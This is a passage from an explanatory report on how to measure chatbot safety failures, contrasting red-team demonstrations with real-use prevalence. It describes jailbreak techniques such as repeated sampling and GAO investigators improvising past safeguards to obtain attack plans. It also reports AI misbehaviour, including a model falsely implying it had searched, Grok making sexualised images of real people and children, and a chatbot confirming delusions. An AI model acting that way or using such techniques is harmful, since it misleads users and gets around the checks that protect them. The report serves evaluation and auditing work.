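| Vulnerable users | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| Determined attackers | 0.1% | 60% | 6 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.09% | 9 |

Attackers account for 0.1% of conversations but cause two-thirds of the failures. Their share is also the hardest to measure, because they have reason to hide. If their true share is 0.01%, with ordinary users making up the difference, the overall failure rate falls to 3.6 in 10,000 conversations. If it is 1%, the rate rises to 63 in 10,000.

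Errors in the red team's 60% matter much less. If the true figure were 90%, the total would be 12 in 10,000, and at 100% it would be only 13. Another thousand attacks would make the 60% more precise but leave the total almost as uncertain. The auditor would learn more by asking the company how many accounts it bans for misuse, although that count would miss the attackers the company never catches.

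The ordinary users' rate is the other weak point. If an auditor tests 520 ordinary conversations and finds no failures, the real rate could still be 0.57%. That would add 57 failures per 10,000 conversations, far more than the other two groups together. To support the 0.01% in the table with clean results alone, the auditor would need about 30,000 of them.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining the highest rates not ruled out for each group compounds the pessimism. Suppose there are 20 groups, each with 5% of use and 150 clean results. The limit for each group is 2%, so the sum weighted by share of use is also 2%. But the 3,000 clean results together rule out any overall rate above 0.1%, so the sum is 20 times too high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends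 carrying the whole range of plausible rates through the calculation.

The assumption that each group's rate carries over can also fail, because small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4, an openly available model, would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. For the most effective rewording of that question, the estimate was about one in five. A tester who wrote only one prompt for each group could therefore be wrong about its rate by several orders of magnitude. Testers should use many phrasings, ideally taken from real people.

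### Replaying real conversations

A company can avoid guessing the mix by testing a new model on past user conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations with the names removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After the release, they graded real conversations in the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

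The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. On the types of misbehaviour where a comparison was possible, they were right 92% of the time, against 54% for a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. This is good evidence that a typical sample predicts rates better than a difficult one.

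Overall, the method did not beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4 it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where the rate had changed appreciably. It badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real product closely enough.

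Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. A detector flagged at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

The forecasts depend on the assumption that next month's users will resemble last month's. That is reasonable for a small update, but less so when a new feature gives people new things to do. The forecasts also leave out business customers, the API and conversations with attached files.

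Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to share them. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's logs, which is surprisingly good for such old data. However, WildChat consists of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' products.

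### How hard did the tester look?

A red team that keeps looking will eventually find rare failures. If a chatbot fails in a certain way once every 500 attempts on average, the chance of seeing that failure at least once in 500 attempts is 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63%. After 1,500 attempts it is 95%. Unless the testers log and report the attempts that didn't produce the failure, readers can't tell a one-in-500 failure from a one-in-two failure.

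Searching also makes the best find look more reliable than it is. Suppose a red team tries 500 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 5%. By luck alone, about six prompts will succeed at least three times in ten. The team could pick one of these and report a success rate of 30% or more. If it ran that prompt another 100 times, it would see about five successes. The original ten runs overstate the rate because the team chose the prompt for doing well in them, a bias the new runs don't have.

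Angell and colleagues measured how much repeating a request can change a test result. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The 1.6% figure is relevant to someone who asks once and gives up, while the 74% figure is relevant to someone with a program that can keep asking and recognise a useful answer.

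An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have succeeded even if the model had refused every time. The judge can't have been that unreliable for every model, because only 17.9% of requests appeared to succeed with Olmo-3-7B under the same conditions. But the judge may have made more mistakes with some models than others.

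### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a test of a million simulated ones, but a popular chatbot could produce it every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on the fact that a chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt. It may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. A larger set of prompts will usually have a higher maximum, and they found that this maximum grows in a regular way as the set gets larger.

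Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in a million attempts (10^−6), and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10^−4). Making the set ten times larger has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would then work about one time in 60, although no prompt in the original test came close to that rate.

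To find the pattern in real data, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods, the points should fall roughly on a straight line. They fit a line to the points and extend it to the number of prompts they expect in real use.

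The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When 900 prompts were used to predict how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which assumed a bell curve for the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

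The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is much lower than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that counted every answer containing a telltale word, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

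Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the number of prompts they tested, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would have cost too much. They also assumed that prompts in real use would come from the same mix as those in the test. That assumption might hold for accidents, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

The method also requires good estimates of very small probabilities, and getting them by repeating the same question takes many answers. Angell and colleagues reduced that number with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by the original model's probability of writing that answer divided by the altered copy's. For example, if 50 of 500 answers from the altered copy are harmful and the original is 1,000 times less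 likely than the copy to write each of them, the original's rate is 50 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, this matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Outsiders can do this only with models whose internal workings are public, because they need access to those workings to alter the copy.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It estimates the rate of a rare event from a series of more common ones. Suppose 10% of prompts produce an answer of more than 1,000 words. The program makes small changes to those prompts and finds that 10% of the resulting answers exceed 5,000 words. It repeats the process and finds that 10% exceed 20,000. The rate for 20,000 words is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The researchers used this method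 to measure excessively long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts.

Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts with a mathematical recipe that turns random numbers into strings of words and word fragments. This gives every model the same test, which is useful for comparing them, but people don't write to chatbots that way. Eshra and colleagues say that readers should not take the results "as estimates of deployment prevalence".

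### Why attack success rates seldom compare

Chouldechova and colleagues examined two reported results for a version of Meta's Llama 2, in which one attack succeeded 89% of the time and a rival attack 31%. The researchers who tested the attacks had generated 392 answers to each harmful request for the first attack, counting a success if the best one was harmful, but only one answer for the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the number of attempts alone could explain the gap.

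To test how well repetition works without a jailbreak, Chouldechova and colleagues sent another Llama 2 model 160 plain requests, 50 times each, at a higher randomness setting. At least one of the 50 answers was judged a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with the same requests and about 50 attempts, the best of 17 published jailbreaks reached 88%, and many of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but most of those jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the plain request.

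The requests also have to be harmful. Some of these 160 asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which a chatbot can reasonably answer. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the category's ten requests.

Finally, a judge's mistakes can make two equally safe systems look different. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be:

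reported rate = (share of real successes caught × *a*) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − *a*))

Suppose that attacks on two chatbots both succeed half the time. With the first chatbot, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 46%. With the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time with both chatbots, so its overall accuracy doesn't show that one rate is too low and the other too high. An auditor who has people check a sample of answers from each chatbot can estimate the two error rates, put them into the formula and recover the true 50%.

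### How instructions shape what red teams find

Two red teams can use the same number of attempts, the same judge and the same chatbot, and find different things because their instructions differ. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They found that instructions ranged from a single line asking people to make the AI behave badly to hundreds of words with definitions, examples and rules.

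To measure the effect, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy), each at three levels of detail. The same AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers used each attack on five models. After they removed faulty responses, 20,812 of the 22,500 remained.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
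|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The averages for level of detail combine two opposite effects. Naming a very specific psychological harm raised the success rate from 20.7% to 22.7%, while naming a very specific physical harm, such as making the poison ricin, lowered it from 14.6% to 12.5%. The researchers think a specific request for something this dangerous triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids.

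In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change in the model under attack shifted them by about 1.31. So if one team attacks chatbot A with instructions about self-harm and another attacks chatbot B with instructions about weapons, the instructions could account for almost as much of the difference in their results as the chatbots do.

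The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. Feffer and colleagues controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions. Something else that the sets with examples had in common could explain their higher success rate. The attackers were language models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions.

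## How outsiders can measure what happens in real use

Red teams and simulated users can measure how often a chatbot fails on a given kind of request, but only data from real use can show how common such requests are. For most chatbots, the company keeps that data in private logs. Outsiders can still collect what a system posts in public, ask users for their chat histories, rely on the developer's own studies, or use the law to make a company disclose data.

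### Sampling what a system posts in public

Grok answers many users in public on X, so anyone can count what it produces there. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

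CCDH estimated how many sexualised images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January by checking a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's roughly 4.6 million images from that period. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok made about three million sexualised images. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000.

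If the sample was random and the total was correct, the sampling error in the 65% figure is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it comes from only 101 images, and the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

The estimates depend more on how a sexualised image is defined than on sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and did not look at the prompts. The three million may therefore include pictures of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women, and estimated at least 1.8 million, or 41% of the total. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes another sample of 20,000 images, 53% of which showed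 people in "minimal attire".

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) came closer to counting abuse. The researchers collected about two million public conversations with Grok, including 51,477 in which it had made an image. A language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A human annotator checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations whose images the researchers could still retrieve. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the rate to 2.94%.

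| Estimate | Period | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Image conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got it | About 3% |

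The earlier 65% figure and the later 3% figure can't be compared to show that the problem shrank, because they count different events in different units, as well as covering different periods. AI Forensics used one measure throughout, so its data are better evidence of a fall. The share it measured dropped from about half to below 10% by mid-January, after X had begun restricting Grok.

The 3% figure also depends on leaving out conversations without images. The confirmed cases make up about one in 1,300 of all two million conversations. Among people who asked Grok for images, 4.2% were responsible for at least one case, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of all cases.

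A public sample misses anything that disappears before the researcher collects it. By 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, so an auditor who started collecting that day would have missed most of them. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations. If all of those had been abusive, the study's abuse rate would have been 5.8%.

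The sampling method may also have skewed the result a little. Ten sock puppet accounts visited Grok's replies page at random times and each time saved the 20 or so newest conversations. The accounts only watched, so they didn't prompt the behaviour they were measuring. But 20 conversations are a larger share of a quiet hour's traffic than of a busy hour's, so the sample probably gives quiet hours too much weight.

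Private use is the largest gap in what outsiders can measure. AI Forensics notes that people used Grok's separate image generator, outside X, to make far more explicit pictures. Most other chatbots post nothing in public.

### Chat histories that users donate

Anyone with a ChatGPT account can download their conversations and give them to a researcher. Donors usually had these conversations before they heard of the study, so the study can't have influenced what they typed.

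Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. These contained 202,590 conversations, of which 15,555 were about health. The researchers used another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade the safety of ChatGPT's replies, and scored each conversation by its worst reply. The high-risk share of health conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. In every country, more than half of the users had received at least one high-risk reply. High-risk health conversations made up only about 1.7% of all the conversations collected.

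Complete histories can also show whether advice suited the person who asked for it. Fasting is usually safe for a healthy adult but may be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. When Gemini was also given what each user had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. A test that sends a chatbot isolated questions would miss this.

The main bias comes from who takes part. The donors were people on a crowdsourcing website willing to sell their chat histories, and someone with an embarrassing illness may have refused or deleted conversations first. The grades are uncertain too. One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and identified a specific fault in each, but no clinician checked them.

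In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to obtain their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. They accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so their figures describe regular users. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply). The average was 1.7 in WildChat, a public collection that outsiders can use in place of OpenAI's logs, and even a sample of its heavy users averaged 2.6. WildChat's users also knew in advance that others would see what they wrote. An auditor who used WildChat to study harms that build up over long conversations would probably undercount them.

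WildChat is also a poor guide to what agents do. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared estimates from WildChat with OpenAI's own records. For six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds. People seldom used chatbots as agents when WildChat's organisers collected the conversations.

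Donated chat histories are hard to share. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) warns that the events people mention over several years can identify them even after their names are removed. The researchers will let academics apply to see part of the text but will not publish it, so few outsiders can check the results.

### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its evidence included examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in a January 2024 blog post that the newspaper had "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by including long excerpts from the articles. It added that the newspaper had either told the model to repeat the text or picked its examples from many attempts. In a court filing the next month, OpenAI put the number of attempts in the tens of thousands.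 The newspaper's lawyers answered that they had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

OpenAI's objection is weak against the claim that GPT-4 could reproduce the articles, because a long excerpt in the prompt doesn't explain how the model could produce the paragraphs that came next. The objection is stronger against any suggestion that ordinary users often read the Times this way. How often they did affects how much money the newspaper may have lost, and can only be measured from the logs.

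Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* (2025) required OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. Without these logs, an estimate of how often people use ChatGPT to get round paywalls could be too low, because people who do so may well delete the conversation.

The news organisations asked for 120 million conversations in July 2025 and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, about 0.5% of those it had preserved, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million and hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' work. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that she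 considered them relevant both to the alleged copying and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated its evidence.

In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations in the sample of 20 million and, if the sample was typical, fewer than 400,000 in everything OpenAI had preserved. OpenAI used the figure to argue for users' privacy, but it also gives a rough upper bound on the base rate of relevant conversations.

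The plaintiffs still had a good reason to want the other conversations. A search for the newspaper's name would miss a reply that reproduced an article without naming its source, and nobody could measure how many such replies it had missed without checking the conversations it left out.

According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The older logs matter because a count made after the filter was introduced would reveal little about how often ChatGPT had copied articles before.

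A court-ordered sample of ChatGPT logs avoids volunteer bias, but any rate measured from it may stay secret unless it comes out in open court. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the confidentiality rules include an "attorneys' eyes only" restriction. The combined lawsuits were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

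### What developers measure themselves

Developers can study far more conversations than any outsider can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a user came to hold false beliefs, or made judgements or took actions that didn't reflect the user's own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then read summaries of groups of similar conversations, which protected users' privacy.

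The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on one. Sharma and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

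The average depends heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind of disempowerment. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the share was below 1%.

Outsiders can't repeat the study, and they have to trust Anthropic's choice of week, categories and grader. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human grade. But one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe", so the severe rate could still be quite inaccurate. But Anthropic did publish some unwelcome results. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

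To make OpenAI's pre-release forecasts of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues replayed only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and they excluded Temporary Chats. Users may opt out of training or use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions, so the forecasts could be least accurate for those conversations. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent also come from data that outsiders can't examine.

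### What researchers have obtained under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to ask very large platforms for data. Under paragraph 12, they can request data already public on the platform in order to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. Under paragraph 4, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data. In principle, that could include counts of how often real users saw advertisements beside extremist posts, which X never gave in its dispute with Media Matters.

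Fontana and colleagues asked X for public data on Grok under paragraph 12 in late 2025, and X refused. They collected their two million conversations without its help. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company also blocked research into such images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. These cases all involve X, so they don't show how other platforms treat such requests.

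Even a successful request for public data would leave out private conversations, as other public samples do. The law also applies to platforms rather than models. AI Forensics pointed out in January 2026 that it covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and app.

### Who can say what is representative

A company can dismiss a test as unrepresentative while keeping private the records that would show what representative use looks like. Outsiders can respond only by running more tests, which the company can dismiss for the same reason. The company can also choose which figures to release. If companies mostly publish failure rates that make them look good, the published rates will be too low on average, even if each one is accurate.

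The privacy argument for refusing access to conversations is strong. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. The people whose conversations went to the Times's lawyers never consented. According to Law360, Wang answered that OpenAI had not shown why its own removal of identifying details and the existing court orders were inadequate. Those safeguards may be enough for a few lawyers under threat of punishment, but they would not justify putting the logs online.

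Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Detailed logs could tell competitors what customers want, and tell attackers which prompts get past the safeguards.

These are good reasons to withhold conversations, but much weaker reasons to withhold a count of bad answers. An auditor could define a bad answer, and the company could apply that definition to a random sample of its logs and publish how many conversations it checked and how many failed. An independent reviewer could read a few hundred of the sampled conversations in confidence to check the grading. As another compromise, Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies test public collections of conversations against their private data, as OpenAI did with WildChat, so that outsiders know how far to trust the public collections.

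A company that says a failure is rare but won't provide even a count is asking people to take its word. Its refusal doesn't show that the failure is common, though, because the company may just fear bad publicity or setting a precedent.

### The legal risks of fake accounts

Researchers who can't get data from a company may turn to fake accounts, which many platforms forbid. Fontana and colleagues accept that their ten fake accounts probably broke X's rules. They describe the method as a last resort after X turned down their official request. Their university's ethics board approved the study.

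In 2023, X sued CCDH, accusing it of breaking the law in gathering data for a study that found a rise in hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but Conger and colleagues note that X's appeal was still pending in January 2026, when CCDH published its estimate about Grok.

Sock-puppet audits carry less criminal risk in the United States than they did in 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues worried that computer-crime law would hinder them. Sandvig and several other researchers challenged that law in court, and in 2020 a federal judge concluded that it does not make breaking a website's terms of service a crime in itself. But a platform can still ban the accounts used in an audit or sue for breach of contract. Researchers may therefore avoid companies that are quick to sue, and those companies could then look safer than their rivals only because fewer people have tested them.

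### Assessors inside the companies

Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders assess their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

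Anthropic and OpenAI began working more closely with outside evaluators in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

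When a company redacts parts of a report, readers have to rely on the judgement of an assessor who has seen them. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report. To reduce readers' reliance on its judgement, METR tries to indicate in the review where such non-public evidence affected its conclusions.

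Access to unpublished evidence can change an assessor's conclusions. In a review published in October 2026, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it had seen examples that the company withheld. Readers still can't inspect those examples, so they must decide how far to trust an assessor that works inside the company with its permission.

Access to a company's models doesn't necessarily include data on what happens to its users. METR's pilot, for example, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the participating companies would pursue aims of their own. To measure and report how often a chatbot gives real teenagers dangerous diet plans, an assessor would need a representative sample of their conversations and permission to publish the rate.

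## How to report possibility and prevalence together

Few outside auditors will get such a sample, so most will have to publish without a rate. They can still describe a demonstration so that readers don't mistake it for a rate. The form below has one part for whether something can happen and another for how often it happens, with a separate entry for the linking assumption.

| Part | Field | What to state |
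|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | Exact condition | The account, prompts, settings and earlier conversation that brought the behaviour out |
| | Attempts and successes | How many independent trials the tester ran, including abandoned ones, and how many succeeded |
| | Effort and skill | The hours, money and expertise that went in, and what the tester told the system |
| | Scoring | What counted as a success, how serious it was, who judged it and how often the judge errs |
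| | System and date | The product, the model version and the day of the test |
| Linking assumption | Reason to expect the same in real use | The assumption, the evidence for it and the best reason to doubt it |
| Prevalence | Unit, population and period | For example, conversations with customers under 16 in one month |
| | Estimate | A rate with its interval, or "not measured" and the data that would measure it |

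The system field is easy to get wrong. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research group, found that ChatGPT's app was safer in its tests than OpenAI's API. But the app ran a different model from the one the group had tested through the API, so the group could not tell whether the difference came from the model or from the app's own safeguards. If an auditor writes only "ChatGPT" in this field, readers won't know that the two tests used different models.

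The linking assumption needs its own entry because two people can agree on every count in a report and still disagree about what the counts mean for real users. For the invented pharmacy chatbot, the entry might read: "We assume that real teenagers push back as hard as our script does. We based the script on 40 forum posts by teenagers, none of whom had used this chatbot." Critics can then challenge the assumption directly, and a later study of real teenagers could settle whether it is true.

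If an auditor leaves the prevalence field blank, readers will probably mistake the nearest percentage, usually the attack success rate, for the prevalence. The pharmacy's auditor could instead write, "This audit did not measure prevalence. A pharmacist could measure it by reading last month's 4,000 conversations with customers under 16." A regulator could ask for that review, which would take about 67 hours at one minute per conversation.

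### The GAO finding in this form

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) opens with a one-page summary. Here is the same finding arranged in the order of the form, with details from press coverage added:

> In spring 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each gave GAO investigators information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Two of the plans were for a vehicle bomb, and two were for an attack on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. GAO tested each platform once and succeeded each time, in under 12 hours. The investigators posed as people who knew little about AI, but they were professionals. Their prepared prompts failed, and they got past the safeguards by improvising with common techniques. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but could not check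 every step. The companies say they have improved their products since. The results carry over to real attackers only if they use similar techniques and try for as long. Some violent people have used chatbots for planning, but GAO did not test whether an untrained person would get as far. It also did not measure how much time a chatbot saves compared with a search engine, or how often chatbots help real attackers. Each company could estimate how often this happens by counting the users who sought help with an attack in a given period, and how many of them received usable help.

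A published version should add the exact model versions and give the result as "four successes in four tests", not "100%". By the usual 5% convention, one success in one test rules out only success rates below 5%, so a similar attempt on the same platform might fail 19 times out of 20. Even if all four platforms were equally easy to get past, four successes in four tests would rule out only rates below about 47%.

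### What existing standards require

Kaur offers a 22-field template for reporting red-team results in which nothing went wrong. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for how the reports developers publish with new models should describe tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers tests in which a program runs a fixed set of questions. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST also warns evaluators in the draft against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. *Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote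 for outside evaluators, builds on the draft. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union.

| Guidance | Conditions | Denominators | Uncertainty | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur | The kind of harm and the method of attack | Exact numbers of trials and failures, in the same unit | An upper limit on the failure rate, with a correction for similar prompts | Positive findings, and the effort behind them |
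| McCaslin and colleagues | Model version, active safeguards and prompting techniques | Numbers of test items and runs | A measure of uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Red-teaming needs more than these criteria |
| NIST's draft | The settings of the test | The number of trials per question is one of the settings | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Anything but automated benchmarks |
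| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | The test procedure and every change made to it | Enough questions and trials for a reliable result | A check of automatic grading against human judgement | Red-teaming, tests of a model's tendencies, and interpretation |

All four cover tests, so none would give a reader the rate in real use. The gap matters most in the network's guidance, because existence proofs come most often from outside evaluators. The guidance excludes red-teaming, the usual way of finding existence proofs, and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in some way. The network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with those, and it may cover the other kinds later.

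Kaur is the strictest about counting, and justifiably so, since a preliminary review by Kaur of nine public safety disclosures found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Kaur argues that filling in the template is mostly a matter of reporting, since a laboratory already has the data. Outside auditors often lack that data. For example, one field is for the distance between the test prompts and each part of real use, and an auditor without logs would have to leave it empty or rely on public collections of conversations.

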